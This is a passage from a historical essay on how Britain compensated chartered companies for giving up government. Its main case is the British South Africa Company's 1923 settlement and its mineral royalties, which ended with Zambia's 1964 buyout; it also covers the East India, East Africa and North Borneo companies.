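The award was also provisional. The commission had not yet valued the land that the company had taken for its own business or given to others for something other than cash, and this value was to be deducted. In May 1921, Colonel Josiah Wedgwood put the land given to others in this way at more than 15,920,000 acres, and said that the company itself had valued land in Rhodesia at an average of 7s 6d an acre (Hansard, 1921). At that price the land was worth £5.97 million, more than the whole award, so the company might have ended up owing the Crown money.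 Wedgwood said the company had offered about £100,000. Winston Churchill, who had succeeded Milner, accepted the acreage as roughly right but doubted that the price reflected the land's value when the company granted it. He did not expect the deductions to wipe out the award.

The deductions could therefore have been small or very large, and nobody hurried to find out. In November 1922 an MP was still asking what the government had done about them, according to Hansard (1922).

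The award did not specify who would pay it. Churchill told Wedgwood that he did not think British taxpayers would have to, because on one view the territory's assets would cover the cost. Wedgwood then asked for an assurance that the government would not sell or mortgage Africans' land to raise the money. Churchill said he could not deal with the question at that stage.

The company now had a strong reason to hurry. At 5 per cent, each year it waited for £4,435,225 without interest cost it about £222,000. The board was spending its "shrinking Capital" on Rhodesia with "the certainty of loss", according to an angry handwritten draft in the papers of Philip Lyttelton Gell, the company's president.

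### The Union's offer and the referendum

While the commission worked, the settlers were organising to replace the company. A meeting at Bulawayo in September 1917 began a movement for responsible government, in which a colony's ministers answer to its own elected legislature. Sir Charles Coghlan, a lawyer, led the movement. His party won eleven of the thirteen elected seats in the 1920 election, and the Legislative Council voted twelve to five to ask for self-government, according to *Europe and Africa*.

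Milner thought this premature. In January 1921, as the Australian and New Zealand Cable Association reported, he proposed to leave the company in charge until after the election due in 1923, and to grant self-government by October 1924 if the new Council still wanted it. Churchill moved faster, appointing a committee in March under Lord Buxton, who as a Liberal MP had criticised the Niger settlement in 1899. Within weeks, Buxton recommended that the colony draw up a constitution and put it to a referendum.

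The company feared a settler government. In 1919 the Legislative Council had questioned whether the company's mineral rights were valid, and the British government had replied ambiguously. The company therefore persuaded the Colonial Office to give its minerals special protection in the new constitution, although officials had at first thought this unjustified. It also looked for a buyer in the Union of South Africa, the self-governing state to the south. The directors believed that only the Union both wanted the territory and could afford to buy the company's assets. They kept the talks secret so that nobody would think the company had begun them.

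The Union found the company's price for the minerals too high, so the parties left them out of the deal. In July 1922 the Prime Minister, Jan Smuts, announced that the Union would pay £6,215,000 for the railways, the unalienated land, public buildings, telegraphs and telephones. The offer would lapse unless Southern Rhodesia joined by the end of March 1924. Press Association's *Southern Rhodesia* explains that the price carried 5 per cent interest from the end of March 1922. Two years of simple interest would have raised it to £6,836,500, so a figure of about £6.8 million refers to the same offer.

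The offer was £1.78 million more than the Cave award, but the award repaid deficits, while the Union's price would also have bought the railways. The Union's price was still attractive because the company would have received it directly instead of over many years. The board recommended union to its shareholders, but the shareholders had no say in the result.

On 27 October 1922 the settlers chose responsible government over union by 8,774 votes to 5,989, or 59.4 per cent. Barratt (2023), in *Great Britain Grants Self-Government to Southern Rhodesia*, puts the white population at about 35,000, of whom some 20,000 could vote. Only 60 of the nearly 900,000 Africans could. The law did not mention race, but its property requirements excluded almost every African, and fewer than 2 per cent of all inhabitants voted.

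Business groups mostly favoured union with South Africa, while farmers and clerks supported Coghlan. Many voters of British descent feared Afrikaner political power in South Africa and an influx of poor whites from there. In *An analysis of the Rhodesian referendum, 1922*, M. Elaine Lee accepts that loyalty to Britain contributed to the result but denies that it was the main cause. The voters rejected South Africa, the buyer that would have paid the company most. They also took a financial risk, because nobody had yet decided how much of the company's compensation their new government would have to pay.

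### The settlement of 1923

The vote left the company with an award it might have to wait years to collect. In February 1923 the British government offered to replace the Cave award with £3,750,000, to be paid on the day Southern Rhodesia became self-governing. It would also take over Northern Rhodesia, where the company's rights were still unsettled, and recognise the company as owner of all the minerals there.

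| | Amount | What it was for | When the company would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's claim | About £7.9 million, or £18 million with interest | Deficits to March 1918 | After its rule ended |
| Cave award, 1921 | £4,435,225, before deductions for land | The same deficits | After its rule ended, with no date fixed |
| Union's offer, 1922 | £6,215,000 plus interest | Railways, unalienated land and public works | Directly, if Southern Rhodesia joined by March 1924 |
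| Settlement, 1923 | £3,750,000 | The award, unalienated land and public works | 1 October 1923 |

The elected members of the Legislative Council agreed that Southern Rhodesia would contribute £2 million towards the cost, which the new colony would borrow. That left the British Treasury to find £1.75 million. In return, the settlers' government got the unalienated land. *Rhodesia* puts the area affected by the 1918 judgment at about 81,000 square miles outside the reserves. Many Africans lived on this land, which the judges had said they did not own. The colony paid at most about ninepence an acre for it, counting the whole £2 million as payment for land and none for the public buildings.

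The government also dropped its claim to money it had lent the company during the First World War, mostly for operations in Northern Rhodesia. According to Hansard (1923), these advances totalled £1,953,826, of which £332,695 had come back as interest. *Europe and Africa* describes the government as cancelling a counter-claim for nearly £2 million. That may overstate the concession's value, because the minister said the government had never decided how much to reclaim.

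The company accepted £685,225 less in cash than the award. At 5 per cent interest, £3.75 million grows to the amount of the award in about three and a half years, so the company did better to take the money if it expected to wait longer than that. It also avoided the deductions for land. If the government would otherwise have reclaimed at least half of the war advances, the settlement was worth more to the company than the whole award.

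Lord Buxton nevertheless told the Lords on 12 July that the company had been "cut to the bone", though he had received the terms only a moment before (Hansard, 1923). He called the bargain a good one for Southern Rhodesia. He also thought the company was being paid mainly for its interest in the unalienated land, although the judges had held that it had no title to that land. The Spectator (1923) thought the company was wise to take less than Cave or Smuts had offered, because it was keeping its minerals and estates, and a colony with so few white taxpayers would prosper more slowly under a heavy debt.

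The directors were resigned to the terms. One of them, Sir Lewis Michell, wrote in July that matters might have been even worse if they had refused. Some shareholders objected, but a majority accepted, and on 1 October the British government paid.

### Did the company resist to the end?

*From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* (2022) finds that the company defended its charter until 1918, then came to accept and finally welcome the end of its rule. Two earlier historians, J. D. Fage and L. H. Gann, had already suggested that the company was inclined to give up governing. Many other historians have written that it fought to keep its power, an account the paper disputes. Lee, for example, wrote in a 1974 thesis that Coghlan's party replaced the company despite opposition from the company, the Colonial Office and South Africa.

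The business historians read 1,222 articles from the *Economist* and the *Financial Times*, which showed what investors could know, and hundreds of letters and memoranda that Gell had kept. Gell saw the company's confidential papers as a director from 1899, then as chairman and president during the critical years. His papers are better evidence of what the board wanted, because a board hoping for compensation might publicly tell its shareholders that it was content to go. The directors also told one another in these papers that they wanted to leave.

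German bombing destroyed most of the company's own archive in the Second World War. Nobody knows whether anyone removed papers from Gell's collection before it reached the public record office in Derbyshire, and the collection contains more about the directors than about the company's staff in Africa.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating whether the company wanted to leave and who should succeed it as one question. The company opposed responsible government because it preferred a buyer who would pay more and feared what Coghlan's party might do to its property, but by then it no longer wanted to govern Southern Rhodesia itself.

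### The new government and the first dividend

Britain annexed Southern Rhodesia on 12 September 1923, though the judges had considered annexation unnecessary for it to own the land. Self-government, which in practice meant government by the white settlers, began on 1 October with Coghlan as the first premier. Britain kept a veto over many matters, but according to Barratt the new government was in practice as independent as any dominion. The African majority had almost no votes, and the landlord of those who lived on the unalienated land was now a government elected by white voters. In 1977 the nationalist leader Joshua Nkomo called the 1922 vote a "fictitious referendum" because the people of the country had taken no part in it.

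The company kept its railways, 4 million acres in Southern Rhodesia, 2.5 million acres in North-Eastern Rhodesia and, for forty years, half the net revenue from unalienated land in North-Western Rhodesia. It also kept its minerals, which later earned it far more than the settlement had. *Europe and Africa* calculates that the public had put nearly £14.5 million into the company by the time it stopped governing. The company used more than half of the £3.75 million to reduce its share capital by a quarter, from £8,768,000 to £6,576,000.

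In June 1924 the company declared its first dividend, of about 2½ per cent. It funded this from a credit balance of £1,012,000 built up before the settlement, not from the British payment. Its shares had fallen to 10s in October 1921. Their price doubled in the year after company rule ended, helped by rising income from mines and railways and by reports of new copper discoveries in Northern Rhodesia.

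## The mineral rights the British South Africa Company kept until 1933 and 1964

The British South Africa Company stopped governing Southern Rhodesia in October 1923 and Northern Rhodesia in April 1924, but it kept the mineral rights in both. Southern Rhodesia bought its rights from the company in 1933. Northern Rhodesia got its own only in October 1964, on the eve of its independence as Zambia, forty years after the company stopped governing there.

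### A right of unknown value

In 1923 nobody could say what the minerals were worth. The company's balance sheet listed its mineral rights, land and concessions together at £5,140,000, according to *Europe and Africa*, but this figure was what they had cost. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* notes that the quality of the ore was largely unknown. Ngoma (2024) explains in *Disentangling Empire and Decolonisation* that Northern Rhodesia was mainly a source of workers for mines in Katanga to the north and in the territories to the south.

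The company's fortune turned out to come from the Copperbelt, a narrow strip about 80 miles long. *The Copper Industry in the Colonial Period* describes it as sparsely inhabited and poor for farming, though the Lamba people had worked its copper since the seventeenth century. The British government wanted to limit the cash it paid in 1923, and rights over unproven ore must have seemed a cheap concession.

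A company that owns mineral rights can collect a royalty, usually a fixed sum per ton or a percentage of the ore's value, without doing any mining. If a mine sells 100,000 tons of copper a year at £100 a ton and the royalty is 5 per cent, the owner of the rights receives £500,000. If output and price both double, the owner receives £2 million, while the mining company pays for the new shafts and machinery. The Niger company had received only half of the royalty, but the British South Africa Company received all of it in the Rhodesias because it kept the mineral rights.

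From 1923 the company gave large mining firms the right to prospect in Northern Rhodesia. They began mining on a large scale in the late 1920s, after the discovery of vast copper deposits. The American-controlled Rhodesian Selection Trust and the South African-controlled Anglo American Corporation came to dominate the Copperbelt. Rearmament and the Korean War kept demand for their copper high after 1945 (Butler 2008, *Mining, Nationalism, and Decolonization in Zambia*). A few weeks before independence in 1964, Time's *Relic of Empire* reported that the territory produced 15 per cent of the world's copper.

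Mineral royalties greatly increased the company's income. In the eighteen months to September 1923, its revenue exceeded its expenses by only £307,000. In 1963, according to Time, royalties from Northern Rhodesia made up $18 million of its $22 million net earnings. At the exchange rate of the day, that year's royalties were worth about £6.4 million, more than the £3.75 million the company had received for giving up Southern Rhodesia, although a pound bought less by then. In April 1964 the Labour MP Fenner Brockway put the royalties at £10 million a year (Hansard, 1964), but he was probably counting them before tax and other deductions.

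### Southern Rhodesia's purchase in 1933

The settlers' government in Southern Rhodesia bought the company's mineral rights there in 1933 for £2 million. The colony made this deal itself, unlike the settlement of 1923. When an MP asked about the terms that July, J. H. Thomas replied for the British government that he had no official information beyond the price, and that the newspapers had published further details (Hansard (1933)).

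The new government may have bought the company's mineral rights because the colony's constitution gave them special protection. It could not easily legislate them away, so it had to buy them if it wanted the royalties. At 5 per cent interest, £2 million cost £100,000 a year, so the purchase would pay for itself if the royalties came to more than that.

Between the purchase and its share of the 1923 settlement, the colony spent £4 million within ten years on buying out the company.

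### Lewanika's kingdom and the Copperbelt

In Northern Rhodesia the company's title was much weaker. It rested on agreements with African rulers, chiefly Lewanika, king of the Barotse, who in 1890 granted rights over his kingdom's natural resources in return for £2,000 a year and British protection. The African Economic History Network's *Regulatory capture in the British Empire* reports that his concession covered regions of the Copperbelt, which he did not rule, and that the company had used deception and had dealt with chiefs who could not read what they were signing.

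The company also had fourteen treaties that Joseph Thomson, an explorer, had collected for it between September and November 1890. The Government of Northern Rhodesia's *Northern Rhodesia (Zambia) White Paper on British South Africa Company's Claims*, published on 21 September 1964, challenged these too. The government doubted that each chief's "headmen and people" could have gathered to witness the signing, as the treaties stated, because Thomson had reportedly travelled so fast. He had signed two treaties on 25 November, each with a chief named Chavira, and the government could not tell whether they were the same man.

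The Foreign Office had approved the company's agreements, but R. H. Meade, a civil servant closely involved in the approvals, doubted that this improved the company's title. He wrote in 1892 that approval "adds nothing to what is conceded to the company by the agreement". Approval therefore could not give the company any right to copper that a chief did not hold.

Britain upheld the company's title, but its ministers avoided saying how far Lewanika's concessions of 1900 and 1909 extended. In 1938 the company settled a long dispute with Yeta III, then paramount chief of the Barotse, and the settlement included an agreed map. The Colonial Secretary, Malcolm MacDonald, eventually approved it, but only on the understanding that nobody would infer the extent of the concessions from the map.

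The government that wrote the White Paper hoped to pay as little as possible, but Ngoma and Klas Rönnbäck came to a similar view of the title after studying the British government's own files. They found that officials called the company's claims "dubious" in internal documents but upheld them anyway. One reason was that mining companies had invested vast sums on the assumption that the company could grant them valid rights, and a successful challenge would have put those investments in doubt. Officials also feared for Britain's reputation, and for its rule in other colonies, if it became known that the government had knowingly accepted a land grab.

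Ngoma and Rönnbäck call this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve a private interest at the public's expense. They reject the earlier historian Peter Slinn's view that British officials did not appreciate what the minerals were worth. Their argument is more convincing for the years after the great copper discoveries than for 1923, when the size of the deposits was still unknown. Some of the officials' motives also had little to do with pressure from the company. By the 1930s the British government had its own reasons not to reopen the question, because it had itself recognised the company's title.

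No court ever tested Lewanika's concession as the Privy Council had tested the Lippert concession in 1918, because the British government settled the company's claim to the Copperbelt's minerals by agreement in 1923.

### An end date for the royalties

White settlers were the first to threaten the company's income in Northern Rhodesia. They had gained a strong position in the colony's legislature by the late 1940s, and their leader, Roy Welensky, wanted the government to have more control over mining. Ngoma writes that the threat of heavy taxes and seizure by the state led the company to negotiate.

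In May 1949 the Colonial Secretary, Arthur Creech Jones, told the Commons that the colony's government had still not begun negotiations with the company (Hansard (1949)). Butler dates the agreement to 1949 and Ngoma to 1950. The company agreed to begin handing over 20 per cent of its net mineral revenue immediately and to give up the rights themselves in 1986. The British government guaranteed the company's rights until then.

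The company gave up less than it might seem. If in 1950 it expected the same income every year for ever and discounted future money at 5 per cent, the income after 1986 would have made up only about 17 per cent of the value of its rights. After also giving up a fifth of its income until 1986, it would still have kept about two-thirds of the total value, and it gained a British guarantee.

The agreement also gave the settlers a share in a title they had been attacking. According to Brockway, Welensky later said that the company had cheated ignorant chiefs to get the royalties. Yet the government that he and the other settlers dominated had agreed to let the company keep collecting most of the royalties for another thirty-six years.

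### The company's defence

The company could argue that the origins of its title no longer mattered, because the British government had repeatedly confirmed it. In 1913 the Colonial Secretary, Lewis Harcourt, told the Commons that the mineral rights rested on concessions "granted by native chiefs and approved by His Majesty's Government" (Hansard's *Mineral Rights in Rhodesia*). Britain recognised the rights again in the 1923 settlement, and the company had given something in return for them by accepting less cash than the Cave commission had awarded it.

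The company's shareholders had also taken a risk. They had gone without a dividend for more than thirty years while it governed. Time credits the company with opening up the Copperbelt and building railways, clinics and some schools. In the 1930s its president, Sir Henry Birchenough, took a similar view. He wrote in the foreword to the British South Africa Company's *Historical Catalogue & Souvenir of Rhodesia* that any history of the Rhodesias "must be for the greater part the story of" the company.

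These are good arguments against the British government, which had encouraged investors to rely on the title and had benefited from the bargain of 1923. They are much weaker against the people of Northern Rhodesia. Africans there had not agreed to the settlement and had received none of the money, and Britain could not give away copper on their behalf by recognising the company's claim to it. The argument from risk also omits that Britain had already paid the company for its losses in governing Southern Rhodesia, and that the mining companies had paid to sink the mines.

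In April 1964 Brockway called the royalties a "robbery" of Northern Rhodesia's resources. Duncan Sandys, the minister responsible, accused him of abusing parliamentary privilege. When another member asked what the people of Northern Rhodesia had ever obtained from their government's agreement with the company, Sandys said he did not think the question was "very relevant".

### Four hours before independence

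Kenneth Kaunda, an African nationalist, became Prime Minister of Northern Rhodesia in January 1964. The company was badly placed to deal with him because it had supported parties that stood for white minority rule and had continued to direct its lobbying at London. When the Northern Rhodesian government asked for a loan to build African housing, the company attached heavy conditions.

The British South Africa Company had prepared for the loss of its royalties by investing on several continents under Paul Emrys-Evans, a former Conservative MP who became president in 1962. By 1964 only $32 million of its $186 million of investments was in Northern Rhodesia. Its holdings included shares in the Hudson's Bay Company. But its investments elsewhere could not soon replace the royalties, which still made up four-fifths of its earnings.

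By the autumn the company had accepted that it would have to hand over the minerals, and was arguing only about compensation. It had asked for £43 million. Time reports that it had expected to collect up to $740 million (about £264 million) in royalties before 1986. Even if royalties had stayed at £6.4 million a year, the remaining twenty-two years of payments would have been worth about £85 million in 1964, discounted at 5 per cent. The company asked for about half that, so it may already have allowed for the chance that it would not be able to collect.

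Arthur Wina, Northern Rhodesia's Finance Minister, went to London in September to stop the British government from writing the company's rights into Zambia's new constitution, according to The Press' *Mineral Rights* (1964). Such protection had helped the company in Southern Rhodesia, and in Zambia it would have forced the new government to change its constitution before taking the minerals. The talks broke down at the end of the month. Wina told Reuter that his government would settle the matter "in our own way", and that Zambians would not pay for resources that belonged to them (NZPA-Reuter's *Talks Break Down*). The two sides' public positions were therefore £43 million apart. Wina flew home threatening to cancel the company's rights at independence on 24 October.

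That date put most of the pressure on the company. Until then it could hope for protection from Britain, which still ruled the territory. Afterwards it would have to rely on a guarantee from a British government with no authority in Lusaka. But if Zambia seized the minerals, Britain would have to honour its guarantee or disown it, and perhaps quarrel with a new member of the Commonwealth in its first week.

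The three sides reached agreement in Lusaka on 23 October, four hours before independence. The company gave up all its mineral rights in Northern Rhodesia for £4 million, less than a tenth of what it had asked for. Britain and Zambia each paid half. The Commonwealth Relations Secretary, Arthur Bottomley, told the Commons that Zambia would not tax the payments and that both were *ex gratia*, meaning that neither government admitted owing the company anything (Hansard (1964)). The minerals passed to the President of Zambia on 24 October.

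The £4 million equalled about seven and a half months of royalties at the 1963 rate. Zambia paid half, which it could recover from royalties in less than four months. The company had valued its rights at £43 million, so £4 million was worth accepting if it thought its chance of getting the full amount was less than about one in eleven. Ngoma finds that the company clearly understood that its rights would probably not survive independence.

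In a later article, *Black power vs. white capital*, Ngoma (2026) argues that the settlement was about more than price, and that the two sides were also fighting over whether colonial property rights were legitimate at all. The two explanations are compatible. Zambia could have seized a company's property even if its title had been perfect, but other investors would then have had more reason to fear for their own. Because the title was doubtful, Kaunda's government could present expropriation as the recovery of stolen property, which made its threat easier to believe.

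Southern Rhodesia had paid £2 million in 1933, and Zambia paid the same for minerals that had become far more valuable. Zambia got better terms largely because it bought the rights hours before it would be free to take them, whereas Southern Rhodesia bought them while its constitution protected them. Neither purchase would have been necessary if the 1923 settlement had set a date for the company's mineral rights to end. The company's rule ended on schedule, but later governments had to buy out its remaining claim on their countries' income, at a price that depended on how much power they had at the time.

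Britain planned to ask Parliament for its £2 million in that winter's supplementary estimates, and to draw on an emergency fund if the payment fell due sooner (Hansard (1964)). Zambia and the company signed a formal agreement on the mineral rights on 14 December. To prepare for the negotiations, the Northern Rhodesian government had commissioned a two-volume study of how the company acquired the minerals. A large team of officials and consultants worked on the study, Maxwell Stamp Associates' *A History of the Mineral Rights of Northern Rhodesia* (1967), but it was not ready until January 1967, more than two years after the company had sold its rights.

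## Three other endings: the East India Company, the Imperial British East Africa Company and North Borneo

The Hudson's Bay, Niger and South Africa companies all settled their price at about the time they stopped governing, and all kept property that earned money for decades. By contrast, Parliament fixed the East India Company's price twenty-five years before the company stopped governing, and an arbitrator fixed the British North Borneo Company's more than two years after it stopped governing. The Imperial British East Africa Company did agree its price on leaving, but it had run out of money by then and kept almost nothing.

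### The East India Company: a price set in 1833

The East India Company began as a trading company in 1600 and came to rule much of India with its own army. The 1833 debate in Parliament over renewing its charter was bad-tempered. According to The Victorian Web, James Silk Buckingham, a radical MP whom the company had expelled from India for attacking it in his newspaper, called it "preposterous" to entrust India to a joint-stock association. Parliament still let the company govern India for another twenty years, but made it close its trading business and put its commercial assets towards governing the country.

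This was the reverse of the later buyouts, in which companies gave up governing and kept trading. The company's directors still ran much of the administration. According to *The Constitution of The East India Company*, they chose the three ordinary members of the Governor-General's council from the company's own servants. They also appointed the fourth, a lawyer with no connection to the company, but needed the sovereign's approval.

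In exchange for the trading business, the Charter Act of 1833 gave the shareholders a fixed income and a date after which Parliament could buy them out:

- They would receive a dividend of 10½ per cent a year on stock with a face value of £6 million. This came to £630,000 a year, which India's tax revenue had to supply.
- The company would put £2 million of its commercial assets into a security fund, which would grow at compound interest to as much as £12 million. The fund guaranteed both the dividend and the eventual repayment.
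- From April 1874 Parliament could redeem the stock by paying £200 for every £100 of face value, or £12 million in all.
- If the company lost the government of India after its twenty years were up, it could demand repayment early.

The company had negotiated some of these terms. It accepted the ministers' plan in general but asked for a fund large enough to redeem the stock in forty years and for the right to early repayment.

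A shareholder with £100 of stock would therefore collect £10 10s a year for forty years, or £420 in all, and then £200. Across the whole company, these payments would add up to £37.2 million. To replace the lost dividend, the shareholder would have to lend the £200 at 5¼ per cent. To an investor content with a 3½ per cent return, the forty dividends and the final payment were together worth about £275 in 1834.

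The security fund was less generous than it looked, because it had to earn about 4.6 per cent a year to grow from £2 million to £12 million in forty years. At 3½ per cent it would reach only £7.9 million, and somebody would have to make up the remaining £4.1 million.

A blog published by the University of Sussex calls the dividend generous and compares it with the compensation that Parliament granted to slave owners in the same year. Ministers needed the slave owners' cooperation to get abolition through, and the blog suggests that the company's shareholders were paid for similar reasons. The comparison fits the political motives better than it fits the property involved, because the shareholders were handing over a real trading business and at least part of what they received was an ordinary purchase price.

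In 1857 a rebellion broke out among the company's Indian soldiers and spread across northern India. Afterwards, according to World History Encyclopedia, the Crown replaced the company's directors as the rulers of British India. Although the company lost its right to govern in a crisis, its shareholders kept receiving their 10½ per cent dividend.

They did so because the dividend was a debt charged on India's revenue, not a share of the company's profits or a fee for governing. It stayed the same no matter who governed the country or how badly. Parliament could have cancelled it, but that would have meant repudiating an obligation it had created itself, and for which the shareholders had already given up their trade. Anyone who had bought the stock since 1833 had also paid for a fixed income, not for a share in governing India.

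The company now had the right to demand its £12 million early, but had little reason to do so, because its shareholders would have struggled to find another safe investment that paid 5¼ per cent. They kept the dividend until the 1870s. The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* then provided for redeeming or exchanging the dividend, transferring the security fund to the Secretary of State for India, and dissolving the company.

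In a last dispute in April 1873, the shareholders objected that the government was taking over the security fund at once, more than a year before they were due to be paid. According to Hansard, the minister answered that he had met their main objection. The two sides were arguing about who should hold the fund until then, since the 1833 Act had already settled how much the shareholders would receive.

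Indian taxpayers had no say in the bargain. After 1858 alone, they paid about £10 million in dividends to the owners of a company that no longer governed them. The fixed dividend had also protected shareholders from the consequences of the company's rule, since their income didn't rise if the company took more money from India or fall when its government there collapsed.

### The Imperial British East Africa Company: a seller that could not wait

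The Imperial British East Africa Company received its charter in 1888 to govern the British sphere in East Africa. That year it also leased part of a ten-mile-deep coastal strip from the Sultan of Zanzibar. By 1895 it was in no position to bargain. John Dillon, who later opposed the Niger settlement in the Commons, said the company "had not only risked its capital, but lost it" (Hansard).

The Spectator reported that the shareholders had voted to accept the government's compromise. They surrendered the charter and all the company's property, apart from any mortgages or claims for money it had lent, in return for £250,000. Parliament was to provide £50,000 of this. The other £200,000 came from Zanzibar, which recovered the large territories it had made over to the company.

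Zanzibar paid four-fifths of the price, formally to buy back its own land. But Zanzibar was a British protectorate, and Britain went on to administer the coastal strip as part of the new East Africa Protectorate, with the Sultan as nominal sovereign. When Hicks Beach told the Commons in 1899 that Parliament had voted a quarter of a million pounds for the company, he was counting Zanzibar's money as Parliament's.

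The company accepted the terms on 27 March 1895, but it could not leave until Parliament voted the £50,000. In May a Liverpool MP asked when the government would relieve the shareholders of the burden, since they were "already seriously impoverished". Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Office minister, replied that no other part of the arrangement could go ahead without the £50,000 (Hansard).

Meanwhile the company had to keep paying for a government it had agreed to give up. In Hansard's *Imperial British East Africa Company*, J. W. Lowther asked whether ministers were stopping the company from handing its concession back to the Sultan, and whether they would cover its expenses while it waited. At the end of May the Chancellor, Sir William Harcourt, promised to include the grant in the government's next request for money (Hansard). On 14 June the Commons agreed to £80,000 for the payment to the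 company and help with the cost of administration (Hansard). If £50,000 of that went to the company, the first year's subsidy for governing East Africa was £30,000, more than half of what Parliament had paid to acquire it.

The directors complained that they had spent the company's money at the government's request. If so, they had a good argument for repayment, on the principle that the Privy Council applied to the British South Africa Company in 1918. But in 1895 no court had established this principle for chartered companies, and a company without money would have struggled to test it in court. The Spectator thought the government had used its legal powers with "some roughness and want of generosity", and guessed that ministers dreaded setting a precedent for other companies.

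If so, the dread had passed four years later, when the government paid the Niger company £865,000. Dillon pointed out how much better that company was doing than the East Africa company had. If the government had been compensating shareholders for their losses, the East Africa company should have received more than the profitable Niger company. Part of the difference arose because the Niger payment also covered land, equipment and a debt. But the Niger company could also afford to carry on as it was if the talks failed, whereas the East Africa company was short of money and lost more with every month of delay.

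Because the company had kept no land, minerals or royalties, no later government had to buy it out a second time. But Britain kept spending on East Africa after the company left, and Dillon guessed in 1899 that the total had reached at least £5 million. He was a hostile witness and gave no accounts, but even a tenth of that sum would be ten times the £50,000.

### North Borneo: hand over first, settle the price later

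The British North Borneo Company, chartered in 1881, governed what is now the Malaysian state of Sabah. It based its claim on concessions from the Sultans of Brunei and Sulu. According to The Press's *British Borneo Company* (1946), the company did no trading of its own. It governed a territory of about 29,000 square miles and 270,000 people, and ran a railway, telegraphs and wharves there.

Unusually, the North Borneo company made a profit from governing. The Colonial Secretary told the Commons that in 1941 the territory had revenue of about £500,000 and spent about £250,000 (Hansard, 1947). The company could therefore ask to be paid for giving up a profit, whereas the Niger and South Africa companies had asked the Crown to repay their losses from governing.

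Then Japan occupied the territory for three and a half years. The Colonial Office's *Annual Report North Borneo for the Year 1948* (1949) describes it as perhaps the most devastated of all British possessions. The company could not afford to rebuild it, and a British military administration ran the territory after the war.

In June 1946 the Crown offered £2.1 million. The company's president, Major-General Sir Neil Malcolm, rejected this as unfair because shareholders would get back only 13s 4d for each £1 share. The company first had to repay £860,000 to holders of its debentures, a form of long-term loan, which left £1.24 million for 1,852,000 shares.

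Malcolm and his fellow directors therefore wanted more than £2.1 million, and they asked the shareholders to let an arbitrator set the price. Hansard (1946) gives the formula both sides had agreed. The arbitrator would estimate the territory's "net maintainable revenue", the yearly surplus it could be expected to go on producing, and multiply it by a number of "years purchase". A surplus of £100,000 at fifteen years' purchase, for example, would give a price of £1.5 million.

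The formula set the method of valuation but not the annual surplus or the number of years' purchase to multiply it by. In 1941 the surplus had been £250,000. In 1947 the new colony expected to spend £1,070,000 and raise £590,000, and even without £500,000 of extraordinary and special spending it would have had a surplus of only about £20,000. At ten years' purchase, the territory would be worth £2.5 million on the 1941 figures and £200,000 on the 1947 figures. The parties had left open whether the arbitrator should value the territory as it was before the war or after it.

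The government was also in a hurry. Lord Winster told the House of Lords that the government could not replace the military administration with a civil one until the transfer took place. The two sides signed on 26 June, and the Crown took full sovereign rights from 15 July, as The Gazette's *North Borneo Cession Order in Council, 1946* (1946) records. The company had given up the territory without knowing how much it would be paid. It could no longer threaten to stay if it disliked the price, though the government could no longer set the price alone.

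Lord Cranborne asked in the same exchange what the people of North Borneo thought. The government had just been embarrassed in Malaya, where people turned out not to hold the views ministers had attributed to them. Winster said the Chief Civil Affairs Officer, who had served in North Borneo for over thirty years, had reported that every community would welcome the change. Winster could not say whom the officer had consulted, but he said some Borneo representatives who had come to London for the Victory Parade seemed to agree.

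The arbitrator, Lord Uthwatt, awarded £1.4 million, a third less than the offer the company had refused. A London report in the Sunday Tribune (1949) dates the announcement to 25 February 1949, more than two and a half years after the transfer. The company's shares fell overnight from 17s to 9s 6d, so investors had evidently expected much more. If the award had to cover the debentures, as the original offer did, it left about 5s 10d for each £1 share.

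The company had gambled that an arbitrator would value the territory more highly than the government did, and it lost. Its shareholders could reasonably feel unlucky, since by 1948 North Borneo's ordinary revenue was again well above its ordinary spending, by $2.3 million in local currency (roughly £268,000). But that recovery came after the Crown took over and with British help, so it does not show that the company could have achieved the same.

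The British government paid the whole award and kept it out of its financial settlement with the colony (Hansard (1948)). This was more generous to the inhabitants than the bargains that left India, Zanzibar, Nigeria or Southern Rhodesia with much of the bill. Britain also forgave a £502,296 loan that the colony had used to redeem the company's old currency. Forgiving the loan added more than a third to the cost of replacing the company.

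Some of the company's promises outlasted its rule better than others. According to Abdul Alim and Bala, the yearly "cession money" owed to the heirs of the Sultan of Sulu continued after the Crown took over. The heirs later turned to arbitration, and in 2022 an arbitrator awarded them nearly $15 billion against Malaysia, which contested the decision in the courts. Rubber growers had planted under concessions from the company, but an MP complained in Parliament that the military administration had broken the terms by taxing rubber at 4 cents a pound (Hansard, 1947).

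The Spectator (1949) called the North Borneo company "the last of the Chartered Companies".

### Weak companies, early formulas and missing cases

The companies in financial trouble got less, because they could not pay for another year of government and had to accept what they were offered. The East India Company's shareholders were due twice the face value of their stock, after forty years of dividends. North Borneo's shareholders got a fraction of the face value of theirs, and the East Africa company accepted a sum that its own directors thought unjust.

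But poor companies also tend to have less to sell. Nobody had made East Africa profitable, and North Borneo was in ruins, so even a fair buyer would have offered little for either. The British South Africa Company doesn't fit the theory well either, since it had never paid a dividend but still got cash and kept its minerals when it gave up Southern Rhodesia. It could wait because it had a court ruling and other property to fall back on, and being able to wait seems to have mattered more than being profitable.

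The East India Company's terms show that agreeing on a sum early can save a lot of trouble. Because the 1833 Act had already fixed the sum, Parliament didn't have to set one in 1858, just after a rebellion, when the company was in disgrace and its shareholders were an easy target. North Borneo's formula, agreed only weeks before the transfer, set a method and left the sum to the arbitrator, Uthwatt. This allowed the handover to go ahead, but Uthwatt still had to resolve the negotiators' disagreement about value.

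A price set early is also hard to revise when circumstances change. Indian taxpayers were still paying in 1873 on terms that had suited the politics of 1833.

These six companies were chosen because they received money, so they cannot show how often payment persuades a governing company to leave, or how often a government removes one without paying. That selection leaves out the Virginia Company, which founded the colony at Jamestown, and the Dutch East India Company, once the richest of all the trading companies. The English courts cancelled the Virginia Company's charter in 1624, and the Crown took over the colony without buying out the investors. The Dutch company collapsed under its debts, and the Dutch state took over what was left at the end of the eighteenth century.

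All six companies also answered to the British Crown. A company strong enough to ignore its own government would be missing from the list, because nobody could have made it sell.

Even the East India Company is a doubtful example of a buyout. In 1833 it sold its trade and kept its power to govern, and it gave up that power only after a rebellion. The payments made its removal easier for the shareholders to accept but did not cause it.

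## Why the companies accepted payment: the cases compared

In all three main cases, the two sides began far apart on what the company's rights were worth, and most people living in the territory had no part in setting the price.

| | Hudson's Bay Company | Royal Niger Company | British South Africa Company (Southern Rhodesia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening claim | Up to £1 million, plus land | No published total; at one time £1 million for the mineral rights alone | About £7.9 million, or £18 million with interest |
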